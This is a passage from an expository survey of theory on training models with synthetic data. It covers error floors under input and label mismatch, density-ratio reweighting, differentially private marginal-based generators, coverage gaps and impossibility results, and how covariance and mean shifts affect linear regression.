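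Xu and colleagues also trained three neural networks on handwritten digits from a GAN. With real training images, the networks reached 96.2%, 97.7% and 99.0% accuracy. Replacing the real images with generated ones hurt the most accurate network least. They attribute this to that network's better fit to the problem. That is plausible, but the networks also differed in size and in their use of convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern across an image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

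### Releasing data for unknown users

An organization that releases synthetic data usually doesn't know which models others will train on them. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3 therefore limits the largest floor over all model classes:

largest floor ≤ 2 TV(P_X, Q_X) + C · (e + e^((2γ+2)/(γ+2)))

P_X and Q_X are the distributions of the inputs alone, and C is a constant. The exponent γ comes from assuming that few inputs have label probabilities close to 1/2. Under P, the probability that η_P is within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^γ. A similar assumption applies to η_Q, and the theorem uses the larger of the two exponents.

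Since e is at most 1 and the complicated power is at least 1, the second term in the brackets never exceeds the first, so it adds little. Without it, the bound has much the same form as the earlier one that separated input mismatch from label mismatch, and that earlier bound needs no assumption about γ. The main change from Theorem 2 is that the bound now includes the whole distance between the inputs, because some users may choose a class that fits badly.

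Training the generator on more real data reduces this worst case, but possibly very slowly. Xu and colleagues analysed a GAN that generates inputs and a neural network that labels them, both trained on m real examples with p input variables. If the input density and the labelling rule each have s derivatives, the expected worst floor is at most of the order of m^(−s/(2s+p)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 real examples and s = 2, this bound is 0.1 for four input variables and 0.46 for twenty, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the GAN can represent the real input distribution and that its training reaches the best solution.

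### A straight line fitted to a curve

The same interaction between inputs and model class occurs in regression. Suppose the true rule is y = x² with no noise, and the model is y = bx. Real inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, while synthetic inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.5. The synthetic labels are all correct.

Least squares sets the slope to E[xy]/E[x²], which equals E[x³]/E[x²] here. For real inputs this is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, and for synthetic inputs it is (1/32)/(1/12) = 0.375. The curve is flatter near zero, so the line fitted there is flatter too. The real squared error with slope b is

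E_P[(x² − bx)²] = 1/5 − b/2 + b²/3

This is 0.0125 for a slope of 0.75 and 0.0594 for a slope of 0.375. The difference, 0.0469, is the floor, however many synthetic examples there are. The error on synthetic inputs is only 0.0008, so we could not detect the problem by testing on held-out synthetic data.

Adding an x² term to the model removes the error floor. Least squares then finds the exact rule from any two different non-zero inputs, and the predictions are correct for inputs up to 1, even though no synthetic input exceeds 0.5.

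Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why a well-specified model has this advantage. Suppose the model gives a probability for each possible label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. The true parameters then have the lowest expected loss at every input, so they also have the lowest average loss over any distribution of inputs. A misspecified model has to trade errors at some inputs against errors at others, and the best trade depends on how common each input is.

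Even a well-specified model needs more data when the inputs are wrong. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, for large enough n, the model's excess risk is at most of the order of Tr(I_P I_Q⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of synthetic examples, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrices I_P and I_Q measure how precisely one example from the real distribution P or the synthetic distribution Q determines the parameters. With two parameters and no mismatch, the trace is 2. For the model with x and x² terms, it would be 80 if the labels had some random noise, so the same accuracy would require forty times as many synthetic examples as real ones.

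Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any rule. But a flexible model may be able to fit the synthetic inputs with many rules that disagree on other inputs. Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters whose values Q can determine. They note that for some more flexible classes, ordinary training is provably not the best method.

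### Reweighting the synthetic examples

When the model is misspecified, one can correct the input mismatch by giving more weight to synthetic examples that are too rare. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed this method. It multiplies the loss of each example by the density ratio r(x) = P(x)/Q(x). An input that is five times likelier in reality than in the synthetic data then counts five times. On average, this turns the synthetic risk into the real one:

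E_Q[r(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The identity holds only if the labelling rule is the same under P and Q, so the weights do not correct label mismatch. It also requires synthetic inputs wherever real inputs occur. In the example above, weighting cannot help because there are no synthetic inputs above 0.5. If instead 90% of synthetic inputs were spread evenly below 0.5 and 10% evenly above it, the density ratio would be 0.56 in the lower half and 5 in the upper half.

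| Inputs used for training | Weights | Slope | Real squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all below 0.5 | None | 0.375 | 0.0594 |
| Synthetic, 90% below 0.5 | None | 0.5625 | 0.0242 |
| Synthetic, 90% below 0.5 | Density ratio | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| Real | None | 0.75 | 0.0125 |

These are the values with unlimited data. In a finite sample, weighting makes the fitted slope less stable, because a tenth of the examples carry half the total weight. If the true rule were a straight line with random noise, both methods would be right on average, but weighting would increase the variance of the slope by 78%. If only 1% of synthetic inputs lay above 0.5, the variance would be nearly 12 times as high.

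Shimodaira showed that the density ratio gives the best weights for a misspecified model as the sample grows without limit, while equal weights are best for a correct model. For moderate samples, the best weights lie in between, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss. Ge and colleagues later proved that, if the density ratio is bounded, weighting is optimal up to a constant factor for certain worst cases of misspecification.

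The density ratio is usually unknown and has to be estimated from samples, which adds error. For generated images, the method may fail altogether. If a classifier can separate real from generated images almost perfectly, as in the experiments by Odunlami and colleagues, the true density ratio is close to zero at almost every generated image, so hardly any of them would receive a useful weight.

### Matching only small groups of variables

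Some generators for private data are designed to reproduce only part of the real distribution. They count how often each combination of values occurs in small groups of variables, such as age band, sex and smoking. A table of these counts for k variables is called a marginal of order k. The generators add random noise to the counts and then build a dataset that matches the noisy counts as closely as possible.

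The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the output. Changing one record can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^ε times its previous value plus δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. This guarantee doesn't cover everything around the generator. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the handling of the sensitive records and empirical tests of privacy as parts of a complete system.

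Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models*, asked how much a linear classifier loses when higher-order relationships are wrong. They compared a model trained on synthetic records with one trained on real records, measuring the loss of both on those same real records. Suppose each dataset has n records with p inputs, scaled so that no record or set of model weights has length above 1. If the counts in every marginal up to order k differ by at most ν in total, the extra loss is at most of the order of

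1/√(k − 1) + (3p)^(k−1) · ν/n

This holds for any convex loss that doesn't change too steeply. For logistic regression, the first term improves to 1/(k − 1).

The proof approximates the loss with a polynomial of degree k − 1. Each term is a product of at most k − 1 inputs and possibly the label, so its average depends only on a marginal of order k or lower. The first part of the bound is the error of this approximation, and the second comes from inaccurate counts. Squared error is already a polynomial of degree two, so the joint distributions of all pairs of variables are enough.

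At a fixed privacy level, the second part goes to zero as n grows, but the first part remains unless k also grows, and increasing k makes the second part much larger. For the Adult census dataset, with 48,842 records and 14 inputs, matching marginals up to order four gives a factor of 42³, or about 74,000. One wrong record changes two counts in a table, which is enough to make the second part about 3, ignoring constants, so the bound is not useful for this dataset.

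Zhou and colleagues also proved a lower bound. When the number of inputs and the order of the marginals grow with n in a particular way, some data distribution makes every generator of this type incur an extra loss of at least order 1/ln³(n). The proof treats the generator and classifier as a single learner that sees only approximate values of averages chosen in advance, and uses a known limit on such learners. In the same setting, a suitable generator achieves an extra loss of order √(ln ln n / ln n), plus a term that shrinks faster.

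Zhou and colleagues call the two bounds nearly tight because both depend on powers of ln n, but the numerical gap between them is large. For a million records, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.0004 and the first term of the upper bound is 0.44. Both fall slowly as n grows, and halving even the lower one would take about 36 million records.

Real datasets were much easier than this worst case. Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data from AIM, a generator that chooses which marginals to measure, and tested them on real records. The table gives the regressions' accuracy at two privacy levels.

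| Dataset | Records | Synthetic, ε = 0.25 | Synthetic, ε = 2 | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 81.2% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| Law | 20,798 | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Compas | 7,214 | 58.7% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Churn | 3,859 | 71.9% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Heart | 303 | 57.2% | 78.0% | 80.2% |

At ε = 2, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset except Heart. Under stronger privacy, accuracy fell most on the smaller datasets, probably because the same amount of noise distorts small counts more. At ε = 1, models trained on AIM's data were at least as accurate as those from two methods that add privacy during training, although Zhou and colleagues thought more tuning could improve one of those methods.

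These results concern linear models, and Zhou and colleagues left decision trees and neural networks to future work. Suppose three independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Any three of these four variables are then independent. A generator that matches all marginals up to order three could therefore produce labels unrelated to the inputs. A logistic regression would lose nothing, because it cannot learn the product rule from real data either. A decision tree with three levels could learn the rule perfectly from real data, but it would do no better than guessing if trained on the synthetic data.

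## What happens in regions the synthetic data never reach?

Synthetic data contain no evidence about inputs that the generator never produces. A predictor's behaviour on such inputs depends on the model class and the training method. Odunlami and colleagues analysed this problem for yes-or-no labels. They assumed that P and Q share a labelling rule, so only the inputs can be mismatched, and distinguished three cases by how much of P the synthetic inputs cover.

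Real and synthetic inputs each occupy a region of the input space. Under full coverage, the synthetic region contains the entire real region. Under partial coverage, it contains only part of the real region. With no overlap, it contains none of it.

The exact definition uses probabilities instead of outlines. Coverage is full if every set of inputs with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. A straight line across the synthetic patch has no area, so inputs spread evenly over the patch have zero probability of landing exactly on it. If all real inputs lie on that line, P and Q do not overlap in this sense, even though synthetic inputs lie close by on both sides.

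### Full coverage

Under full coverage, weighting synthetic examples by the density ratio r(x) gives the real risk, as in Shimodaira's method. If this ratio never exceeds B, then for any loss that cannot be negative,

R_P(f) ≤ B · R_Q(f)

Odunlami and colleagues applied this step to the excess log loss. They then used a standard inequality, which says that the excess classification error is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss. For a classifier trained on n synthetic examples, this gives

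excess risk ≤ C · √(B · (ε + c/√n))

Here ε is the lowest excess log loss that the model class can reach on synthetic data, c grows with the complexity of the class, and C is a constant. Training on real data gives the same bound with B = 1. If ε is zero, the bound falls like n^(−1/4) in both cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

The mismatch changes only the constant, but the constant can be large. With B = 25, reaching the same value of the bound takes 625 times as many synthetic examples as real ones. The number actually needed is probably smaller. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function by adding a penalty for roughness to the squared error. They proved that the lowest error any method can guarantee depends on n/B, and that kernel ridge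 regression reaches it up to a logarithmic factor. By this result, B = 25 requires about 25 times as many examples.

Kernel ridge regression doesn't need the density ratio at each input, only B, which sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has to weaken as B grows so that the fitted function can be rougher than the true one. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a fixed limit on roughness doesn't allow this. Ma and colleagues constructed problems with B proportional to n^(2/3) in which the error of ERM never goes to zero, while the error of kernel ridge regression falls like n^(−2/9).

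### Thin coverage

The density ratio r can grow without limit even when coverage is full. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the real inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the synthetic inputs one with variance 0.9. The further an input is from the centre, the rarer it is in the synthetic data relative to the real data. The average of r² under Q measures how much these extreme ratios matter. For a synthetic variance v between 0.5 and 1, this average equals v/√(2v − 1), which is only 1.006 for v = 0.9. It is infinite when v is 0.5 or less.

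Odunlami and colleagues proved a slower rate for inputs in a bounded region, assuming only that the average of r^s under Q is finite for some s above 1. The square root in their bound then becomes the power (1 − 1/s)/2. When s = 2, this power is 1/4, so the bound falls as n^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many examples.

In regression, reweighting avoids this slowdown. Ma and colleagues multiplied each squared error by the density ratio r, capped at √(nV²), where V² is an upper bound on the average of r². The error then depends on n/V², up to logarithmic factors. The slower rate for classification may therefore come from training without weights, or from the method of proof. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates the density ratios needed for the weights from unlabelled real and synthetic inputs, again with a cap,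 and proves optimal or near-optimal rates for the resulting regression.

### A classifier that is wrong only in the gap

Suppose Q gives zero probability to a region M where real inputs occur. Consider a classifier that predicts the likelier label outside M and the less likely label inside it. It has the lowest possible synthetic risk, because synthetic inputs never fall in M, but the highest possible risk on real inputs in M. If M contains 20% of real inputs and the less likely label occurs 10% of the time everywhere, the best classifier has a real risk of 0.10, while this classifier has a real risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the synthetic and real inputs did not overlap at all, its real risk would be 0.90.

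Odunlami and colleagues' Theorem 4 applies to any model class that contains a close approximation to this classifier. If a member of the class disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction ε of real inputs and at most a fraction ε of synthetic inputs, its synthetic risk is within ε of the best possible, and its risk on M is within ε of the worst possible.

No measure computed from synthetic examples can distinguish the classifier from the best one, because the two give the same answers on every synthetic input. They have the same training loss and the same error on held-out synthetic data, and unlimited synthetic data would not change this. The predictor f_Q is therefore not unique, and the mismatch floor depends on which of the predictors that do equally well on synthetic data the training method produces.

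A classifier can fail on real inputs even when the synthetic inputs lie very close to them. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses an example in which real and synthetic inputs alternate along a line. If the real inputs are the even thousandths from 0 to 0.998 and the synthetic inputs are the odd thousandths from 0.001 to 0.999, all equally likely, the Wasserstein distance between the inputs is only 0.001. But the two sets don't overlap, so a classifier can be right about every synthetic input and wrong about every real one.

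### Why unlabelled real inputs are not enough

People who train on synthetic data often also have some unlabelled real inputs, which could show them where the synthetic data have gaps. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that having these inputs does not guarantee an accurate predictor, even if the synthetic and real data follow the same labelling rule.

In the example with thousandths, suppose all synthetic labels are negative. The real labels could be all negative or all positive, and both cases are consistent with a shared labelling rule because no input occurs under both P and Q. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. In at least one case, the error is therefore at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for every learning method and any number of examples.

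The divergence d_F does not reveal the danger either. For a model class of thresholds, d_F is only 0.002, because any interval contains almost the same number of real and synthetic points. The earlier bound based on d_F remains valid because it also includes λ, the lowest sum of real and synthetic risk, which is close to 1 if the real labels are positive.

A small λ also does not guarantee a low real error when the divergence is large. Suppose synthetic inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with negative labels between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive labels elsewhere. All real inputs lie above 0.9. The model class contains rules that predict "positive" below some cutoff and "negative" above it. A cutoff of 0.7 is wrong for 10% of synthetic examples, while always predicting "positive" is wrong for 20%, so ERM chooses 0.7. The table gives the real error with and without reweighting the synthetic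 examples to match the real inputs.

| Real labels | λ | ERM | ERM with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| All negative | 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

If the real and synthetic inputs above 0.9 alternate as before, both rows are consistent with a shared labelling rule, and the learner has the same data in both. Whether reweighting helps or harms therefore depends on something the learner cannot observe. Learning is possible when the divergence and λ are both small, but assuming a shared labelling rule cannot replace either condition.

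The difficulty remains even without artificial labels that change from one thousandth to the next. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that even when a small, known class contains a perfect predictor for the real data, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a version of this result in which the labelling rule is Lipschitz, and another in which synthetic inputs are at least half as likely as real ones.

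This can happen with full coverage. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, half of them labelled positive with no pattern, and the synthetic inputs are spread evenly over all of them. Real inputs come either only from the positive half or only from the negative half, and the class contains the rules "always positive" and "always negative". The learner can tell which rule is right only when the same input appears in both the synthetic and the real sample. With a thousand examples of each, it can expect one such match. The bound for full coverage still holds but is useless here, because neither rule fits the synthetic data, which makes ε large.

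Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which most of the required examples can be unlabelled real inputs. The learner then needs no more labelled synthetic examples than is usual for the class.

### Changing the inputs or declining to answer

One could try to close the gap by transforming the inputs until the real and synthetic ones overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the risk that the transformation discards information needed to predict the label, possibly more for real data than for synthetic data. In the example with thousandths, merging each real input with the synthetic input next to it would make the overlap perfect, but if the two inputs have different labels, no prediction for the merged input could be right for both.

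A learner that can decline to answer avoids the impossibility theorems. The algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) first trains a classifier on the labelled synthetic data. It then searches the model class for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees on many of the unlabelled real ones. It rejects every input on which they disagree and repeats the search. If the class contains the true labelling rule, the share of real inputs that the classifier answers wrongly plus the share of synthetic inputs that it rejects is at most of the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of labelled examples, which equals the number of unlabelled ones, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

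The guarantee allows the rejection rate for real inputs to exceed the rate for synthetic inputs by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. When the distributions don't overlap, that distance is 1, so the algorithm may reject every real input. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm on handwriting, training it on only lower-case letters and testing it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It rejected mostly capitals and classified the remaining letters with high accuracy.

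### How smoothness restores a guarantee

A classifier that is wrong only in the gap has to change its answer between a synthetic input and a nearby real one. Limiting how fast predictions can change therefore rules it out when the gap is narrow enough. For their Theorem 7, Odunlami and colleagues considered predictors that output log-odds a(x), which are positive for one label and negative for the other. These change by at most L_a per unit of distance, and the true log-odds a*(x) change by at most L*. Around each synthetic input where the predictor agrees with the best classifier, one can draw a ball with radius

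min(|a(x)| / L_a, |a*(x)| / L*)

Neither the predicted nor the true log-odds can reach zero inside the ball, so the predictor gives the same class as the best classifier there. The excess risk is therefore at most the probability that a real input lies outside all the balls.

Suppose the predicted log-odds at some input are 2, which means a probability of 88%, and L_a is 10. The prediction cannot change sign within a distance of 0.2. If the true log-odds are 3 and L* is 5, the true answer cannot change within 0.6, so the ball's radius is the smaller distance, 0.2. The theorem helps explain why training on synthetic data can work. It cannot certify a particular predictor, because nobody knows the true log-odds.

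Odunlami and colleagues also derived a version that uses the Wasserstein distance between the inputs:

excess risk ≤ C · √(ε + c/√n + L · W₁)

L combines the limit on the predictor with a limit on how fast the true label probabilities change. This resolves the apparent conflict with other bounds based on Wasserstein distance, which also need a smoothness condition. For example, Shidani and colleagues assume a Lipschitz model class in their bound for mixtures of real and synthetic data.

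In the example with thousandths, a predictor with log-odds of 2 at a synthetic input and −2 at the real input next to it changes by 4 over a distance of 0.001, so L must be at least 4,000 and L · W₁ at least 4. If the gap shrinks, L has to grow by the same factor, so the bound always allows for this failure. But if the class has a fixed L, L · W₁ goes to zero as W₁ does.

Stricter limits on the predictor can increase ε, because a class of very smooth predictors may fit even the synthetic data badly. The bound is also loose. If L · W₁ is 0.01 and the other terms are zero, it still allows an excess risk of 0.14.

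### Coverage by nearby inputs

A lack of overlap can be harmless, as when synthetic inputs are spread over a map and real inputs lie on a road across it. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) measured coverage by comparing the probabilities that the synthetic distribution P and the real distribution Q give to a ball of radius ρ around a real input. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which, up to a constant, the ratio of the synthetic probability to the real one falls no faster than ρ^γ as ρ shrinks. It is 0 if the density ratio is bounded. It is 1 for the road, because the map has one more dimension than the road.

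Suppose the label probabilities are Lipschitz and the real inputs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions. With n synthetic examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the closest training inputs, has an excess risk of at most the order of n^(−1/(2 + d + γ)). No method can guarantee a faster rate, even if it knows both input distributions. Each unit of γ slows the rate as much as an extra dimension would. In the road example, where d = γ = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as many synthetic examples, but only 8 times as many real ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 synthetic examples give the same bound as 1,000 real ones.

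In the reverse case, where the synthetic inputs lie on the road and the real inputs fill the patch, γ is infinite and the synthetic data hardly help. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Some generators probably produce inputs that occupy fewer dimensions than the space around them. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed this for networks that turn a short list of random numbers into an image. If the network turns 100 numbers into 12,288 pixel values, its images occupy at most 100 dimensions. If the real images also lie on a lower-dimensional surface, a perfect classifier can separate the two sets however close they are, except when the surfaces align in special ways. In their experiment, a new network learned to separate a GAN's images from real ones with 100% accuracy, sometimes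 in fewer than 50 training steps. Diffusion models may give positive probability to every possible image, so it is less clear whether they leave gaps.

### Experiments with disks

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the case where synthetic data cover the whole region of the real data, using points in a plane. Synthetic inputs filled a disk, and real inputs filled a ring inside it. The probability of a positive label rose with height. They trained a small neural network on either real or synthetic points and repeated this with 100 random seeds. The error on real points fell at a similar rate for both, perhaps slightly faster with real training data. With few training points, results varied much more for synthetic data, probably because some samples had hardly any points in the ring.

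In the next experiment, the real and synthetic disks started in the same place, and the researchers gradually moved the synthetic one away. The direction of the move affected the error more than whether it left a gap. When they moved the disk upwards, across the boundary between the two labels, one class disappeared from the training data and the error rose steeply to the level of guessing. At an upward shift of about 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst did no better than guessing. When they moved the disk sideways, along the boundary, the median error stayed well below the level of guessing even after the disks no longer overlapped.

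They also deliberately built the classifier from Theorem 4. With the disks fully separated sideways, they added real points with inverted labels to the synthetic training data. The resulting network came within 0.17 percentage points of the lowest possible error on synthetic data and within 0.16 percentage points of the highest possible error on real data.

### Experiments with generated images

For a more realistic test, Odunlami and colleagues used 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and image generators used the captions as prompts, so that the real and generated images would have similar content. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated 10,400 images. HunyuanImage 3.0 generated only 1,000 because of the computation it requires, making 32,200 generated images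 in total.

A network that had not seen ImageNet during its original training could tell these generated images from real photographs almost perfectly, on average across the eight classes. The researchers then trained another classifier on correctly labelled generated images and real images with inverted labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so testing on generated images alone would not have revealed its failure on real ones.

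These results don't prove that the generators leave gaps. Only perfect separation of the whole distributions would show that they don't overlap, and no finite test can establish that. If a generator drew 1% of its images from the real distribution and the rest from somewhere entirely different, a classifier could separate equal numbers of real and generated images with 99.5% accuracy, even though the generator would cover the whole real distribution and the real-to-generated density ratio would be at most 100. The network may also have relied on differences in resolution or file compression, which don't necessarily affect whether an animal is recognizable.

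The deliberately built classifier's error rates are also compatible with full coverage. Since R_P(f) ≤ B · R_Q(f), they require only that B be at least 0.9925/0.005, or about 199. In the worst case, coverage that thin could still leave a predictor wrong about almost every real image while it makes very few errors on generated ones.

But building this classifier required real images with deliberately wrong labels. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different architectures on generated images in the ordinary way, architectures with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. They attribute this to how neural networks generalize beyond their training data, but why this generalization is so much better than the worst case is still unknown.

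## Which differences between real and synthetic inputs matter in linear regression?

Gaps in coverage do much less harm in linear regression. Once the synthetic data determine the coefficients of a linear rule, they determine its prediction at every input, including inputs that the generator never produces. If the true rule is linear and has the same coefficients for real and synthetic data, unlimited synthetic data recover it and the mismatch floor is zero. Input mismatch then affects only how many examples are needed to learn the rule, and theory gives that number almost exactly.

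### The cost of a wrong covariance

The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. The covariances of p features form a p × p covariance matrix Σ. A feature's covariance with itself is its variance, so the diagonal of Σ contains the variances, and its trace, Tr(Σ), is their sum.

Suppose that every label is y = βᵀx + ε, where β is the list of true coefficients and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the synthetic inputs. Least squares then gives

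β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The second term is the estimation error, which comes only from the noise and averages to zero. On a real input x, the prediction misses the best one by (β̂ − β)ᵀx. Suppose for now that all inputs are centred, meaning that every feature has mean zero under both P and Q. Averaging the squared miss over the noise and the real inputs gives σ² Tr[Σ_real (XᵀX)⁻¹]. The matrix XᵀX is roughly n times the synthetic covariance. Its inverse is on average somewhat larger than this suggests, and dividing by n − p instead of n corrects for that:

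excess risk ≈ σ²/(n − p) · Tr(Σ_real Σ_syn⁻¹)

If the two covariances are equal, multiplying one by the inverse of the other gives the identity matrix I, whose trace is p. With 100 features, the excess risk is then about 0.1σ² for 1,100 examples but about 10σ² for 110, because 110 examples barely outnumber the coefficients.

The table applies the formula to two features. In reality, both have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, so Σ_real is I.

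| Synthetic variances | Synthetic correlation | Trace | Examples for an excess risk of 0.002σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 1 and 0.04 | 0 | 26 | about 13,000 |
| 1 and 25 | 0 | 1.04 | about 520 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 10.5 | about 5,300 |

In the second row, the synthetic covariance is diag(1, 0.04), so the second feature varies only a fifth as much as it does in reality. Its coefficient is hard to estimate from such a narrow range, and the estimation error leads to larger prediction errors on real inputs, which vary more. The trace rises from 2 to 26, so reaching the same accuracy takes 13 times as many examples. More variation than in reality has the opposite effect, and in the third row synthetic data are more useful than real data.

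Correlations matter even when each feature has the right variance. In the last row, the two synthetic features almost always move together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. If instead the real features have a correlation of 0.9 and the synthetic ones have none, the trace is still 2, so the mismatch does not reduce accuracy here.

The excess risk goes to zero as n grows, however large the trace is, unlike that of the misspecified straight line fitted to y = x². It can stay above zero only if the synthetic inputs do not vary at all in some direction, because then no number of examples determines the coefficient in that direction. Losing only part of the variance makes the data less informative. For example, if a generator retrained on its own output loses half of every variance, the trace doubles.

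When the noise is normally distributed, this trace equals the one in the bound from Ge and colleagues, so a better method of fitting could reduce the excess error by at most a constant factor.

### Means with synthetic data alone

Real and synthetic inputs rarely have the same mean. Ge and colleagues analysed a case where the p synthetic features have mean zero and variance 1, while the real features have variance v and means α₁ to α_p. In this case, vp plus the sum of the squared real means replaces the trace. With 100 features and v = 1, real means of 0.1 raise this quantity from 100 to only 101, while real means of 1 raise it to 200.

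Most regressions also fit an intercept. For this case, Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give the excess risk for large n as

σ²/n · [1 + Tr(Σ_real Σ_syn⁻¹) + (μ_real − μ_syn)ᵀ Σ_syn⁻¹ (μ_real − μ_syn)]

where μ_real and μ_syn are the lists of feature means. The last term is the squared distance between the means, measured in synthetic standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. For a single feature with equal variances, the bracket is 2 if the means agree and 11 if they are three standard deviations apart. Noise tilts the fitted line around the centre of the synthetic data, so the error grows with distance from that centre.

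Someone who knows the average real label, perhaps from a census, can remove this part of the error without any labelled real examples. Shifting all predictions so that their average over real inputs equals the known average reduces the bracket from 11 to 1 in this example. A method that Hou and Zheng studied also rescales the predictions to match the known variance of the real labels. When the noise was small compared with the signal, this method was nearly as accurate as their best one, which took much more computation.

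### Why the mean shift disappears when real data are added

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, asked which generated examples to add to a real training set. In their theory, P and Q each describe the images of one class, n and p grow in proportion to each other, and the model has no intercept. They left the inputs uncentred because subtracting the class mean from a test image would require knowing its class.

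For synthetic data alone, they proved that the excess risk approaches

σ²/(n − p) · [Tr(Σ_real Σ_syn⁻¹) + m²(1 − c²)]

Here m is the length of the real mean and c is the cosine of the angle between the real and synthetic means, both measured after rescaling the inputs so that the synthetic covariance becomes I. Without an intercept, only the direction of the synthetic mean matters. When the synthetic mean is large, least squares estimates the slope along that direction very precisely, so a real mean in the same direction adds nothing to the error.

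Suppose there are 100 features, the real and synthetic covariances are both I, and every real feature has mean 1. With 2,000 synthetic examples, the excess risk is about 0.053σ² if the real and synthetic means point in the same direction and about 0.105σ² if they are perpendicular. In the perpendicular case, replacing half of the synthetic examples with real ones reduces the excess risk to about 0.053σ².

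The average of the 1,000 real labels is already a good estimate of the correct prediction at the mean real input, with a variance of only σ²/1,000. Least squares on the combined data does at least as well at that input. The synthetic examples no longer need to provide this information, so their mean hardly matters.

In their proof, Rezaei and colleagues treat the means as a low-rank disturbance of the data. If all inputs are stacked as the rows of a matrix, the means contribute a matrix with only two different rows, one for each mean. This matrix has rank at most two, so it affects at most two of the p directions in which the inputs can vary. The inputs lie far from zero in those directions, and the coefficients there are easy to estimate. Almost all of the real mean lies in those directions too, so it contributes only on the order of 1/p to the excess risk. The other directions together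 contribute an amount that does not shrink as n and p grow. With synthetic data alone, the disturbance contains only the synthetic mean, and any part of the real mean perpendicular to it falls in directions where the coefficients are harder to estimate.

The theorem requires the real and synthetic datasets to each have more examples than features, and the ratio of synthetic to real examples to be bounded. The variances must also stay within fixed limits in every direction. The mean shift still matters when there are very few real examples. With perpendicular means, 10 real and 1,990 synthetic examples would give an excess risk of roughly 0.09σ², close to the result for synthetic data alone.

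### The best synthetic covariance

The covariances continue to matter after real data are added. Let λ₁ to λ_p be the eigenvalues of Σ_syn Σ_real⁻¹. Each is the ratio of synthetic to real variance in one direction. The excess risk for n_real real and n_syn synthetic examples, n in total, approaches

(σ²/n) Σ 1/(a₁λᵢ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the positive solutions of

a₁ + a₂ = 1 − p/n  and  a₁ + (1/n) Σ a₁λᵢ/(a₁λᵢ + a₂) = n_syn/n

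*Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) had derived this formula for centred inputs, and Rezaei and colleagues proved that it holds for other means as well. If the examples far outnumber the features, a₁ and a₂ are close to the synthetic and real shares of the data, and the excess risk is about

σ² Σ 1/(n_syn λᵢ + n_real)

In each direction, a synthetic example therefore has the same effect as λᵢ real ones. In the earlier case with variances of 1 and 0.04, adding 1,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 real ones reduces the excess risk from 0.002σ² to 0.00146σ². Adding about 370 real examples instead would have the same effect. The real data also prevent the much larger excess risk of 0.026σ² that the synthetic examples would give alone.

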